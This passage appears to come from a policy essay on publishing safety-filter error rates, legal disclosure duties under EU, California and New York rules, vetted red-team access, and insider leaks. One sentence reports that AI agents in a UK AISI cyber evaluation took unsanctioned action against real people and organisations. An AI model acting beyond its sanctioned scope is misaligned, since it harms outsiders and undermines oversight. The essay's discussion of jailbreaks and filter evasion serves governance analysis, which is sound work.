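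Companies now publish some of these figures. OpenAI's exploit results for GPT-6 Astra cover both vetted users and the standard safeguards, and roughly fit the first two columns. Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5's cyber classifiers belong in the middle column because nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards.

Attackers can use the figures to choose a target, even though the figures don't explain how to bypass a filter. Suppose 100 attackers each attempt one task, half at company B and half at company C. About 5 succeed at B and 35 at C, for a total of 40. If they all read the table and choose C, 70 succeed. If publication embarrasses C into building a filter as good as B's, the total falls to 10. Assuming C would otherwise have done nothing, publication prevents more harm than it causes over a year if C finishes the repair in less than six months. The company could also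 show the last column to a regulator first and publish it after the repair.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from August 2, 2026 the European Commission could demand information, gain access to models or order recalls.

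Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part of the code that covers filters. A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version. The company can't redact this copy unless a national security law requires it. The report must list the topics on which the model should refuse and describe all the safety measures and their limitations. It must also compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do, which gives the regulator something close to FAR.AI's comparison.

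The public gets much less information. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must publish summaries that describe in general terms the risks they found and the safeguards they use. A company can meet this requirement without publishing any error rates.

Under the code, companies must normally give enough outside testers free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and can't retaliate against testers who follow certain rules. Companies normally can't delay publication of a tester's findings by more than 30 business days, whereas secrecy agreements for bug bounties can last indefinitely. Longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. A universal jailbreak for biology might well qualify, so testers may have the least freedom to publish their most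 important findings.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies most fully to developers with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. They must also publish any general restrictions on the model's use, which is a limited form of scope disclosure.

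These developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require them to send the full text to the state, so normally nobody outside the company compares the two versions. Much of a filter's design could also count as a trade secret, even if publishing it wouldn't help attackers.

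California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a jailbreak counts as one only if it has led to serious harm. A company that learns of a universal jailbreak no one has used therefore doesn't have to report it. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

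New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows redactions, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws gives an individual user the right to know that a filter has acted. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. Article 17 requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they remove a post, restrict its visibility or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. They must also say whether they used automated tools to make the decision.

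This duty fits social media much better than chatbots because it covers restrictions on information that a user has supplied and asked the service to store. A filter that blocks an answer restricts something the company's own model would have written, so a refusal or a switch to a weaker model probably doesn't require a statement of reasons. An account ban fits better if the company stores conversations for its users and bans someone because of what she typed. The company would then have to give notice when it is least useful to somebody probing the filter.

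### Whether insiders are a good substitute for the public

Vetting tends to favour people who belong to a recognised organisation. Anthropic designed its trusted access programmes for security organisations and a small number of life scientists, and the US government has a say in how far access to Mythos 5 expands. The government's export controls of June 2026 show that it can exclude foreigners abruptly. A self-employed researcher in Kenya may be as capable as a tester in London but have no way to get access.

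Such a researcher can still attack the released product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people who test a released model independently may publish without its approval. Anthropic says that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams with deeper access find subtler flaws, so a company has reason to use both. The EU code also makes companies publish the criteria by which they choose outside evaluators, which at least lets rejected applicants see which criteria they didn't meet. But these measures only help people who want to test a filter, not a biologist who fails the vetting and still can't use the model for her work.

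Testers with privileged access may depend on the company that gave it to them. In the survey, OpenAI listed UK AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, though it gives all outside testers free use of its models. It also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions, and it publishes its own summary of their findings.

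That promise deals with fees, but access is the bigger problem. A tester can do without one company's fee but can't test a model without access to it, and a company that offers access voluntarily can choose a more agreeable tester next time. The best solution is access that the company can't withdraw. The EU code moves in that direction, and the Commission's legal powers go further because they don't depend on the company's consent.

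Insiders can also leak. If everyone who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% when 20 people know it and about 86% when 2,000 do. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Testers can cause trouble without leaking anything. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and has since tightened its security.

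A company can limit the damage from a leak by revealing less to larger groups. Vetted users may number in the thousands, but they can leak only a login, which the company can cancel. A filter's architecture and known weaknesses are much harder to replace, so only a few testers should see them. The company should also follow Kerckhoffs's principle and build the filter to work even if its design leaks.

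Finally, government officials may be as secretive as the companies. The news site The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. If a company says the government has checked its filter, but the government won't say what it checked, the public has to trust both.

Governments have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the results of classified tests, but hiding the testing procedure is much harder to justify. A list of the kinds of test, the standard for passing and the number of models that failed at first would barely help an attacker. UK AISI already publishes some of its methods and results, including a critical finding about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks, and companies continue to work with it. A second government can add a check, because a company that gives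 the AI Office an unredacted report can't rely on American officials to keep a weak filter secret.
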